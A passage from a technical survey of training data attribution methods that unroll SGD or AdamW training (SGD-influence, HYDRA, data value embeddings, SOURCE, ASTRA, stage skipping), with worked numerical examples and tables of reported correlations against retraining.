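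The unrolled derivative is too low by 0.125 for all three examples. It predicts the parameter shifts exactly because the curvature is constant, but it treats the query loss as linear. This omits the quadratic term, which adds $\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$ to the loss for a shift of 0.5 in either direction. In a neural network, the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the predicted shift also contains an error.

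The unrolled derivative also scores consecutive duplicates more evenly. In the earlier case of two consecutive copies, the first copy's in-run score was four times the second's. The unrolled derivative gives both 0.0625, and each has a removal effect of 0.094.

### Computing and testing SGD-influence

Carrying a separate shift forward for every example would be slow. Hara and colleagues work backwards from the query instead, which gives the same answer for all the examples at once:

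1. During training, save the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step.
2. Set a vector $u$ to the query gradient at the final model.
3. Go back to the last step, $t$. For each example $z$ in its batch, add $\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,u\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$ to the example's score.
4. Replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$, then repeat from the third instruction for the step before.

The fourth instruction requires only one Hessian-vector product per step. Storage is the larger obstacle, since saving the parameters of OPEN-1B at each of its 80,957 steps would take about 260 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling for a model with more than about 300,000 parameters, though a later method, MAGIC, computes exact derivatives for much larger models.

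Hara and colleagues tested the estimates on sets of 200 training examples so that they could remove each example in turn from every epoch and replay the same batches. The examples were census records, posts from two computer hardware forums, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. The researchers trained logistic regression models and small neural networks, and repeated the experiment 100 times with different samples. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the estimated and measured effects.

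| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, classical | Neural network, SGD-influence | Neural network, classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Forum posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better than the classical influence function throughout, but it was far from exact for the neural networks, even though those runs lasted only 100 steps. A $\tau$ of 0.45 means that it ordered almost three quarters of the pairs correctly. The test was also slightly lenient, because Hara and colleagues measured the true shift in the parameters but multiplied it by the gradient of the validation loss, which leaves out any error from treating that loss as linear.

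They then used the scores to clean data for image classifiers trained for 20 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained normally for 19 epochs and dropped the chosen images only from the last one, which amounts to restarting from the checkpoint after epoch 19. Removing 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10 significantly reduced test error, averaged over 30 repetitions. SGD-influence outperformed the classical influence function. Tracing back through only the last epoch worked about as well as tracing back through all 20, which is unsurprising because the images were missing only from that epoch.

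Mathematical guarantees provide little assurance for longer runs. For neural networks, the error bound that Hara and colleagues prove grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the number of steps $T$, but they assume a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$ and curvature that shrinks as training goes on. These learning rates add up to at most $2C$ however long the run is, which limits how far the parameters can move and rules out schedules where more steps allow more movement.

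### Setting the Hessians to zero: HYDRA

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, avoid the cost of the Hessian by leaving it out. While training runs, they track how the parameters respond to each example's weight, and they set the Hessian of the training loss to zero. Every factor $I-\eta_kH_k$ then becomes $I$, apart from a slight shrinkage due to weight decay. For SGD without weight decay, the prediction is

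$$R(z)\approx\nabla L(q,\theta_T)\cdot\sum_{t:\,z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

This is a gradient sum like TracIn's, except that the query gradient always comes from the final model. In the three-step example, it gives 3 for A, −1.5 for B and 0.75 for C. The signs are right, but A scores four times as high as C because the sum doesn't halve A's contribution at later steps.

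Dropping the Hessians cut the time Chen and colleagues needed to track 20,000 images through one epoch of training from about 49 hours to about 3 minutes. They also state a theorem that the error from dropping the Hessian eventually vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially. This can't be true in general, because such learning rates add up to a finite total, so the late steps are too small to remove an error that built up early.

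To measure the error from ignoring the Hessian, Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on FashionMNIST for 200 epochs. They scored 500 training images with the full unrolled derivative, which includes the Hessian, and with HYDRA, which omits it. HYDRA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the full derivative's scores and disagreed in sign for 1.4% of images. For the classical influence function, the correlation was 0.820 and the signs disagreed for 13.0% of images. HYDRA therefore approximated the full derivative well for this one network, but the test doesn't show that either predicts the effect of removing an image.

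They did retrain in a test with wrong labels, in which they mislabelled 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, discarded the lowest-scoring 80% and trained again. Accuracy rose from 31% to 72%, compared with 42% using the classical influence function. This is a strong result for cleaning a very noisy dataset but, like TracIn's label tests, weak evidence about the effect of removing a single example. Bae and colleagues found that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good attribution, so the close agreement on FashionMNIST may not carry over to other models.

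### Data Value Embedding

SGD-influence requires a new pass back through the run for every query. Wang and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that one pass serves all queries. They separated the query gradient from the rest of the formula and called the rest the example's data value embedding:

$$e_s(z)=\eta_s(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s),\qquad R_s(z)\approx\nabla L(q,\theta_T)\cdot e_s(z).$$

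In this version, $\eta$ includes the division by the batch size, and $H_k$ is the sum of the batch's Hessians instead of their average. Once the embeddings exist, scoring an example for a new query takes a single dot product.

To compute the embeddings quickly, Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with a matrix built from gradients, which they call the generalized Gauss–Newton approximation. With $g_x$ for the gradient of example $x$ at step $k$,

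$$H_k\approx\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_k}g_xg_x^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by a vector $v$ gives $\sum_x g_x(g_x\cdot v)$, so the calculation needs only gradients and dot products.

For a classifier with two possible answers, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is $p(1-p)$, while the approximation uses $(1-p)^2$. When $p=0.9$, the approximation gives 0.01 instead of 0.09, and when $p=0.1$, it gives 0.81 instead of 0.09. These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct. But if the model has fitted its training data very closely, the approximation underestimates how strongly later examples reduce an earlier example's effect.

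The backward calculation keeps a running matrix $M$:

1. Start at the last step with $M=0$, so that the embedding of each example in the last batch is $\eta g$.
2. Add $e\,g^\top$ to $M$ for every example in the batch.
3. Go back one step and give each example in that batch the embedding $e=\eta(g-Mg)$. Then repeat from the second instruction.

The term $Mg$ removes the part of an example's effect that later examples override. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and the gradients are single numbers. If the last example has a gradient of 1, its embedding is 0.3. An earlier example with the same gradient has an embedding of $0.3(1-0.3)=0.21$. With more than one parameter, an earlier example whose gradient is at right angles to the later example's gradient would keep its full 0.3. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about quantum computing, which loses influence if many similar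 documents follow and keeps it if few do.

For a language model, $M$ would be as large as the Hessian. Wang and colleagues therefore compress the gradients with random matrices during training, as Traceprop later did, and keep 1,024 numbers per layer. They also give each layer its own $M$, which ignores interactions between layers. A user can then choose a query after training, compute its gradient at the final model, compress it the same way and take the dot products.

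For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes and were computed from the saved gradients at 668 examples per second. LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the classical influence function, needed about the same storage but processed only 42 examples per second, because it has to recompute every training gradient at the final model.

The method can also score examples against an intermediate checkpoint. Wang and colleagues divide the training run into stretches, process them in parallel, and save the product of the step matrices for each stretch. Combining these products carries an embedding forward to any later checkpoint, so the scores can cover the same span of training as a run restarted from a checkpoint.

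### Tests against single removals

Wang and colleagues tested the embeddings on small networks trained with plain SGD on a tenth of MNIST. They picked 100 images at random, removed each in turn and replayed the same batches. In one version, they removed the image only from the last epoch. In the other, they removed it from every epoch and predicted the effect by adding up its embeddings.

For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.818 when an example was removed from the last epoch and 0.682 when it was removed from every epoch. Wang and colleagues also report high correlations for a simpler, fully connected network after three and ten epochs. After ten epochs, the classical influence function's scores for that simpler network had almost no correlation with the measured effects.

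These replays are good evidence that the unrolled formula works for single examples, at least on small models with short horizons. When an image is removed from the last epoch, its effect has less than one epoch to change, so the 0.818 doesn't measure how well the method predicts the effect of an occurrence early in the run. These tests also used full gradients, so they did not test the random compression. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues compared compressed scores only with less strongly compressed ones, because scores without compression required too much computation.

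They trained the language models with AdamW but scored them with the SGD formula. Deng and colleagues later measured rank correlations ranging from 0.015 to 0.715 for this method on AdamW runs, and derived a version that unrolls AdamW's updates.

The embeddings also did well at choosing data in the CIFAR-10 comparison that included in-run Data Shapley. A network trained on the highest-scoring fifth of the images reached 39.1% accuracy, about four percentage points more than with a random fifth. Selecting images by the in-run scores had done no better than random selection. But the embeddings were no better than the in-run scores at finding the mislabelled images.

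### When in training an example matters most

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to compare data from different stages of the Pythia-410M run. They averaged the scores in each batch and divided by the learning rate, so that the schedule itself would not determine the result. They found three phases:

- For roughly the first 2,000 updates, influence on the final model was very high.
- It then fell to a long low stretch.
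- Later in the run it rose again, and the later an example appeared, the higher its score.

The formula suggests that this happens because gradients are very large at the start of training, so the first examples keep a substantial effect even after thousands of later steps have reduced it. Once gradient sizes level off, the number of remaining steps matters more. An example from the middle of the run then loses more of its effect than one near the end, because many more steps follow it.

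The pattern was similar for GPT-2 trained from scratch, but not for every pretrained model. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on the Pile, influence did not rise towards the end. The curves show effects predicted by the SGD formula, not effects measured by removing data from these runs.

An experiment on choosing batches provides some independent evidence for the phases. For each update, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many texts as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched those of a validation batch. Selecting texts this way only during the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 achieved 96% of the improvement from doing so throughout, while selecting them only in the early phase achieved about half.

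They also report that the combined schedule covers less than half of the run and cuts the computation needed for selection more than fivefold, but these figures are hard to reconcile. They say the early phase takes up less than 4% of training. If that phase lasts 2,000 updates, the full run has more than 50,000, and the updates after 20,000 make up over half of it.

An example's influence can peak sharply or change sign between checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2026) reports both effects when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, in a toy model and in language models.

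### Removing an example from every epoch

For a run of several epochs, Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each occurrence separately and add up the results. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, point out that this leaves something out. When the example's turn comes round again, the factor $I-\eta_kH_k$ includes the curvature of the example's own loss. In the run without the example, that loss is missing from the batch and can't pull the parameters back. The corrected update is

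$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx\Big(I-\eta_kH_k+\frac{\eta_k}{B}H_z\Big)\Delta_k+\frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\qquad\text{if } z\in\mathcal{B}_k,$$

where $H_z$ is the Hessian of the example's own loss. At all other steps, the update is the same as before.

Suppose the training set is one example with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, the parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and training lasts two epochs. The parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Without the example it would stay at 0, so removing the example shifts the final parameter by −0.75. Removing the first occurrence causes a shift of −0.5. The uncorrected method halves this to −0.25 at the second step, then adds −0.25 for the second occurrence, for a total of −0.5. The correction cancels the halving and gives −0.75.

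The uncorrected sum is still the exact derivative with respect to the example's weight. For a tiny change in weight, the missing term is negligible because it is a small fraction of an already small shift. The term matters when someone uses the derivative to predict the effect of removing the example completely from a run of many epochs, especially with small batches. It makes no difference to the effect of removing a single occurrence, or to a run like OPEN-1B that uses each document at most once.

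Shi and colleagues tested the correction by retraining without each of 400 examples, using 20 random seeds and the same three kinds of data as Hara and colleagues. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ between predicted and measured changes in validation loss.

| Data | Logistic regression, sum | Logistic regression, corrected | Neural network, sum | Neural network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
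| Census records | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
| Forum posts | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| MNIST | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.401 | 0.406 |

For the neural networks, the gains in ranking are small compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviation 0.13 to 0.16). On MNIST, the correction improved the predicted size of the effects more than their ranking, reducing the typical error from 0.0034 to 0.0020. Shi and colleagues report that it roughly halved the error for neural networks on longer runs. Their theory doesn't support their further conclusion that the corrected method's error, as a fraction of the original method's, shrinks towards zero as training goes on. They compare upper bounds on the two errors, and the original method's actual error may be far below its bound.

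The correction also requires much more computation, because the extra term differs from example to example and a single backward pass can no longer score them all. With $n$ examples, the corrected method needs about $n$ Hessian-vector products at each step, where the original needs one. Each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so scoring every example this way takes at least as much as retraining without each one, which would give the exact answer. Shi and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by applying the correction only to the last layer, only in the early epochs or at a random half of the visits, and they accept that this loses some accuracy.

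## Approximate unrolling from a few checkpoints: SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step of a run. Bae and colleagues developed SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation) to estimate a similar derivative from a few checkpoints, six in most of their experiments. It replaces the thousands of step matrices in the unrolled formula with a few averages.

### From single steps to segments

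The calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the unrolled derivative for SGD and average it over the random choice of batches. An example lands in a given batch with probability $B/N$ and then moves the parameters by $\eta_k/B$ times its gradient, so on average it contributes $\eta_k/N$ times its gradient at every step.
2. Divide the run into $L$ segments. They can be real stages of training or simply its early, middle and late thirds. Segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps.
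3. Within each segment, treat the gradients and Hessians as stationary, meaning that they vary around a fixed average, and as independent from one step to the next. Estimate the average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ of the example and the average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ from the checkpoints in the segment, and take the average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$.
4. Replace the product of the segment's step matrices with one matrix, $S_\ell$.
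5. Add up what the example contributes at each step of the segment, after the segment's remaining steps have shrunk it. Call the total $r_\ell$.
6. Multiply $r_\ell$ by the matrices of all later segments, add up the results and take the dot product with the query gradient at the final model.

In symbols,

$$\begin{aligned} S_\ell &= (I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell}\approx \exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell),\\ r_\ell &= \sum_{j=0}^{K_\ell-1}\bar\eta_\ell(I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{j}\,\bar g_\ell\approx\big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell,\\ R_{\text{avg}}(z)&\approx\frac1N\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,r_\ell . \end{aligned}$$

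The matrix exponential extends a fact about ordinary numbers: $(1-x/K)^K$ approaches $e^{-x}$ as $K$ grows. It applies this separately to each eigenvector of $\bar H_\ell$, a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The factor by which it does so, the eigenvalue $\sigma$, is the curvature in that direction. Both matrices therefore reduce to functions of one number:

$$F_S(\sigma)=e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma},\qquad F_r(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

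$F_S$ is the share of an earlier shift that remains after the segment, and $F_r$ is the segment's weight on the example's average gradient. The table gives both for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature $\sigma$ | $F_S$ | $F_r$ | $1/(\sigma+0.1)$ | $1/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
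| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

Only the last few steps matter in a high-curvature direction, while in a nearly flat one the contributions from all steps add up almost in full, to a maximum of $\bar\eta K=10$. If an identical segment followed, an example used only in the first segment would still have a weight of $9.5\times0.90=8.6$ where the curvature is 0.01, but almost zero where it is 1 or more.

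### A damped influence function

The fourth column of the table is close to $F_r$ everywhere. It is too low by at most 23%, and it has the right limits at both ends. With a single segment, SOURCE therefore becomes approximately

$$R_{\text{avg}}(z)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top(\bar H+\lambda I)^{-1}\bar g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\bar\eta K}.$$

This is the classical influence function with two changes. The Hessian and the gradient are averages over the run instead of values at the end, and the Hessian has a small constant $\lambda$ added to its diagonal. Practitioners already add such a constant, called damping, to make the Hessian invertible, but they have to choose it by hand. Here the learning rate and the number of steps determine its value. A shorter run gets more damping because the parameters have less time to move in the flat directions, where the undamped formula predicts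 enormous effects.

The formula needs adjusting for other optimizers. For SGD with momentum, Bae and colleagues divide the learning rate by one minus the momentum factor, which makes it ten times larger at the usual momentum of 0.9. For AdamW, they treat the divisor as a fixed matrix within each segment, so the formula leaves out the training example's effect on that divisor.

### EK-FAC: a Hessian in compact form

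Applying $F_S$ and $F_r$ requires the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix far too large to store. Bae and colleagues therefore approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC first drops the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's nonlinearity and keeps the part that comes from the loss. The remaining matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, has no negative curvature for the usual losses. Negative curvature can make $F_S$ very large. For example, with $\bar\eta K=1{,}000$ and a curvature of −0.01, $F_S$ would be about 22,000.

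EK-FAC then treats each layer separately. As in the ghost dot-product, let $a$ be a linear layer's inputs and $b$ the derivatives for its outputs. If $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, two small tables determine the layer's curvature matrix: the average of $aa^\top$ and the average of $bb^\top$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while each table has a million. Pairing the eigenvectors of one table with those of the other gives a million directions for the layer. As a last correction, EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from gradients instead of multiplying the two tables' eigenvalues.

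EK-FAC computes the derivatives $b$ using labels sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. In the two-answer classifier discussed earlier, this gives the correct expected curvature, $p(1-p)$, whereas data value embeddings use $(1-p)^2$.

SOURCE repeats the EK-FAC calculation and recomputes the training gradients at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and does both calculations once per averaged model, so with three segments it takes about three times as much.

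### An average over data orders

Because its derivation averages over batches, SOURCE estimates how much an example helps on average across possible data orders from the same starting parameters, rather than the effect of removing it from the order the run actually used. Bae and colleagues chose the average because the effect in any single run may be noisy and idiosyncratic. They also consider it an advantage that the method needs no record of when each example appeared.

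The three-step example with A, B and C shows how much the two effects can differ. We can average the removal effects over all six orders. For SOURCE, we use one segment. The recorded run computed its gradients at the parameter values 0, 2 and 1, whose mean is 1, so the average gradients are −3 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The product $\bar\eta K$ is 1.5, so $F_r$ is 0.78.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
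| Removal effect in the recorded order | 0.875 | −0.625 | 0.875 |
| Average removal effect over six orders | 1.64 | −0.61 | 0.32 |
| SOURCE | 1.17 | −0.39 | 0.39 |

SOURCE ranks A far above C, which is right on average because A pulls the parameter further towards the query's optimum whenever it comes late. But in the recorded order, A and C matter equally.

A checkpoint restart replays one data order, while SOURCE averages over positions in a segment, so even a flawless SOURCE estimate would disagree with the restart. The size of the disagreement depends on curvature. If each example appears once in the segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, then where the curvature is 1, the last example keeps all of its initial shift and one from 50 steps earlier keeps about 0.5%, but SOURCE assigns both the average, 10%. Where the curvature is 0.001, every example keeps at least 99%, so the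 average is accurate for all of them. SOURCE should therefore predict the effect of removing a single occurrence tolerably well if that effect acts mainly through flat directions, and poorly if it acts through steep ones. SOURCE always gives the same score to two copies of a document in the same segment.

Shorter segments reduce the problem because they narrow the range of positions an example could have. Someone with the log of the run could also put the example's position directly into the formula. If $m$ steps of the segment remain after the update that used the example, the example's weight along a direction would be $\frac{\bar\eta}{B}e^{-\bar\eta m\sigma}$ instead of $\frac1N F_r(\sigma)$. This would give an estimate for the recorded order from the same few checkpoints, though still with averaged gradients and Hessians. The experiments by Bae and colleagues don't include this version.

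The stationarity assumption is the other weak point. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically while a large transformer pretrains. In the Pythia-410M run, for example, the influence estimates from data value embeddings dropped steeply after about 2,000 updates. A segment covering the first third of that run would mix this short early phase with many thousands of later updates.

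### Tests by retraining from scratch

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with models of up to 120 million parameters. For the LDS, they used 100 subsets, each a random half of the training set. Each retraining run began from scratch, with a new data order and usually new initial parameters, so the measured effects were the kind of averages SOURCE is meant to predict.

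TracIn and SOURCE used the same six checkpoints, which SOURCE grouped into three segments. TRAK and the influence function used the final model. Bae and colleagues also tested a second version of each method, averaging the scores from ten separately trained models, though TRAK has its own way of combining models, each trained on half the data. The LDS figures below are for a small network trained for 20 epochs on a tenth of FashionMNIST.

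| Method | Scores from one model | Scores from ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE also had the highest single-model LDS on the other tasks. With ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. HYDRA's LDS was low, even though its scores had matched the full unrolled derivative almost perfectly on another FashionMNIST network. Either that agreement was specific to that network, or matching one run's derivative almost perfectly is of limited help in predicting an average over runs.

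Some of SOURCE's advantage over the influence function may come from better damping rather than from following the run through its segments. Bae and colleagues gave the influence function a damping constant of 0.00000001, whereas the one-segment formula would have given about 0.002 for this FashionMNIST run.

Averaging scores over ten separately trained models improves the results because it brings the scores closer to the target, which is an effect averaged over seeds. For a restart of one recorded run, adding scores from the nine other runs could just as well make the prediction worse.

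### Unfinished runs and two-stage training

The classical influence function assumes that training has converged, so Bae and colleagues also tested the methods on runs that clearly hadn't. They corrupted 30% of the targets in FashionMNIST and in a regression dataset on the strength of concrete, and stopped training after three epochs. TracIn did better than the influence function, the reverse of their order in the longer runs, and SOURCE did better than both. The same thing happened with linear models, where the gap between SOURCE and the influence function narrowed as the number of epochs grew. This is good evidence that the influence function did worse because training hadn't converged, since there is no other obvious reason for SOURCE to do better early in the training of a linear model.

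In a second experiment, Bae and colleagues trained models on one dataset and then on another. One network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees for 20 epochs, and then digits rotated by 30 degrees for ten more. A larger network trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on art paintings. The examples to remove came from the first dataset, and the queries came from the second. SOURCE treats each stage as a segment and needs only the product $S_2r_1$, where $r_1$ is the example's contribution in the first stage and $S_2$ shrinks it to account for the second. Influence functions and TRAK can't represent separate training stages, so for those methods they scored the examples as if both datasets had been mixed. In these two-stage runs and the three-epoch runs, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten.

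Measuring these effects required repeating both training stages. For second-stage data, the checkpoint between the stages would be an ideal place to restart, and SOURCE would need only its last segment.

### Flipped predictions and single removals

Bae and colleagues also tested each method by removing the training examples it ranked as most helpful. They took 100 test examples that the original models had classified correctly with all five seeds. For each one, they removed increasing numbers of its top-ranked training examples, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the models now misclassified it. This took up to 1,800 training runs per method on each dataset. On all four datasets, removing the examples SOURCE chose flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. This included CIFAR-10, where SOURCE hadn't scored highest on LDS with ten models. This test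 is closer than LDS to how people use attribution, because it depends on the top of the ranking, while LDS takes every example's score into account.

Bae and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in every method's LDS on single removals to noise between training runs, and their results on linear models support this. For those models they could avoid the noise by computing the exact optimum with and without an example. The influence function's LDS was then high for single removals, and it rose as the removed groups got smaller. But a linear model at its optimum also satisfies the formula's assumptions, so the result doesn't prove that scores for single examples are accurate in a neural network. Replaying training with a fixed data order would remove most of the noise, but it would measure an effect that SOURCE doesn't estimate. A direct test would need to average many paired replays, with a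 different data order for each pair.

### Better inverse-Hessian products: ASTRA

EK-FAC's assumptions introduce an error that more computation can't reduce. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, a different team from the one behind data value embeddings, use it only as a starting point. Their method, ASTRA, looks for the vector $x$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)x=v$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian and $v$ the query gradient. It repeats the correction

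$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-v\big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation of $G$ and $\alpha$ a step size. The bracket measures how far $x$ is from solving the equation. Computing it takes only products of $G$ with a vector, which ASTRA estimates on small batches.

Suppose that along one direction the damped curvature is 0.1, EK-FAC estimates it as 0.2, and $v$ is 1. The right answer is 10, and EK-FAC gives 5. With $\alpha=1$, the corrections give 7.5, then 8.75, halving the error each time. The older approach leaves out $P$, so its step size is limited by the direction of highest curvature in the network. If that curvature is 50, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.02, and halving the same error takes about 350 steps. In practice, ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps.

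Wang and colleagues gave the EK-FAC and ASTRA influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies, so their comparison isolates the quality of the inverse. They measured the LDS on seven tasks, using 1,000 to 10,000 retrained models for each. The ASTRA influence function reached about 0.5 on many tasks with one model, and often 0.6 with several. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 to 0.6 with several models. The network for this task consists mostly of convolution layers, which apply the same weights all over an image, and EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for such layers. These assumptions probably also explain SOURCE's weaker result on this task.

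ASTRA improved SOURCE on most tasks as well. Wang and colleagues replaced $F_r$ with the damped inverse and solved for it accurately. They kept EK-FAC for the matrices $S_\ell$ because they found no sign that a better approximation there would help.

They also measured the LDS after keeping only the part of the solution in directions above a given curvature. The scores were much worse when only steep directions were kept. Most of the predictive information therefore lies in low-curvature directions, where later training erases the least of an example's effect and the example's position in the run matters least. This is encouraging for using SOURCE on restarts, but the evidence comes from small networks and from effects averaged over seeds.

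### Skipping a whole stage

Some questions concern a stage of training as a whole: did a fault come from pretraining or from fine-tuning? Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would behave if a stage had never happened. Like SGD-influence, their method carries a shift forward step by step, but it follows the optimizer's momentum along with the parameters. Let $v$ now be the velocity, the running sum of gradients in SGD with momentum, with momentum factor $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Skipping step $t$ leaves out the changes $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ and $v_{t+1}-v_t$, both known exactly from the log. Each later step multiplies this pair by

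$$M_k=\begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each step's score is the dot product of the final parameter shift and the query gradient. Summing these scores over all the steps in a stage gives the stage's score.

This sum can be badly wrong for stages longer than one step. It shrinks each step's effect through the later steps in its own stage, but a run that skips the stage never takes those steps. In the three-step example, if we skip A and B as one stage, A moved the parameter by 2, which B and C shrink to 0.5, and B moved it by −1, which C shrinks to −0.5. The stage's score is therefore zero, yet training on C alone raises the final query loss by 0.875. A better method is to take the difference between the checkpoints at the two ends of the stage, which is 1, and carry only that through C. This gives 0.5, the exact shift in the parameter.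 Zhang and colleagues treat skipped steps this way when they prove a bound on the error, so the bound doesn't apply to the sum.

Their main test actually restarts training from a checkpoint. They trained models in three stages on different data and saved a checkpoint at each boundary. To remove a stage, they started the next stage from the checkpoint before the removed one. They kept the same data and settings but reset the momentum and the learning-rate schedule, as happens when each stage is a separate job. The table gives the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated and measured effects of each stage. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added up data value embeddings over the stage. They didn't compare their method with SOURCE.

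| Task | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | Embeddings | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Stage score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| | Stage score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | Embeddings | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| | Stage score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The stage score did better in eight of the nine comparisons, which suggests that including momentum and weight decay helps. The results in the third column are less impressive because the effect of the last stage doesn't need to be estimated. Nothing follows that stage, so skipping it just means using the checkpoint before it, and evaluating the two saved models gives the exact effect. The correlations also measure only how well the method ranks test examples by how much a given stage affected them, not whether it ranks the stages correctly.

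Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking in a smaller experiment. They split a hair-colour training run into ten stages and scored each by its estimated effect on how well the model predicted gender, a feature it should have ignored. As predicted, retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the correct gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

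Their error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps after the start of the skipped stage, so they expect late stages to be the easiest to score. The hair-colour results fit that expectation, but the X-ray results contradict it. The method also needs gradients and optimizer states from every step, and saving them made training a small image network three to four times slower. SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints and can treat each stage as a segment, so it is more practical for long runs without full logs.

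## How optimizer, learning rate and horizon affect single-example predictions

The replay tests of data value embeddings used small networks trained with plain SGD, while most large models train with AdamW. Deng and colleagues ran similar tests on AdamW runs. They dropped one example from one update, replayed the rest of the log and compared the change in query loss with the predicted change. They trace the gap between the two to three sources:

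- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran, such as a different optimizer.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations in a formula that does describe the right procedure. The main one is the first-order approximation, which extends the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight to full removal.
- System error comes from rounding and hardware. It affects the replays themselves, so a better formula can't remove it.

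### A missing example under AdamW

A case with one parameter shows how inaccurate an SGD formula can be for AdamW. Suppose the batch gradient is 1 at every step, late in a run without weight decay. Both of AdamW's running averages then equal 1, and each update moves the parameter by the learning rate $\eta$. In one batch, one example contributes 0.5 of the gradient. The table shows how far removing that example shifts the parameter, in units of $\eta$, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$.

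| Updates, including the changed one | SGD formula | AdamW, first order | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 13 | 0.500 | 0.130 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.128 |

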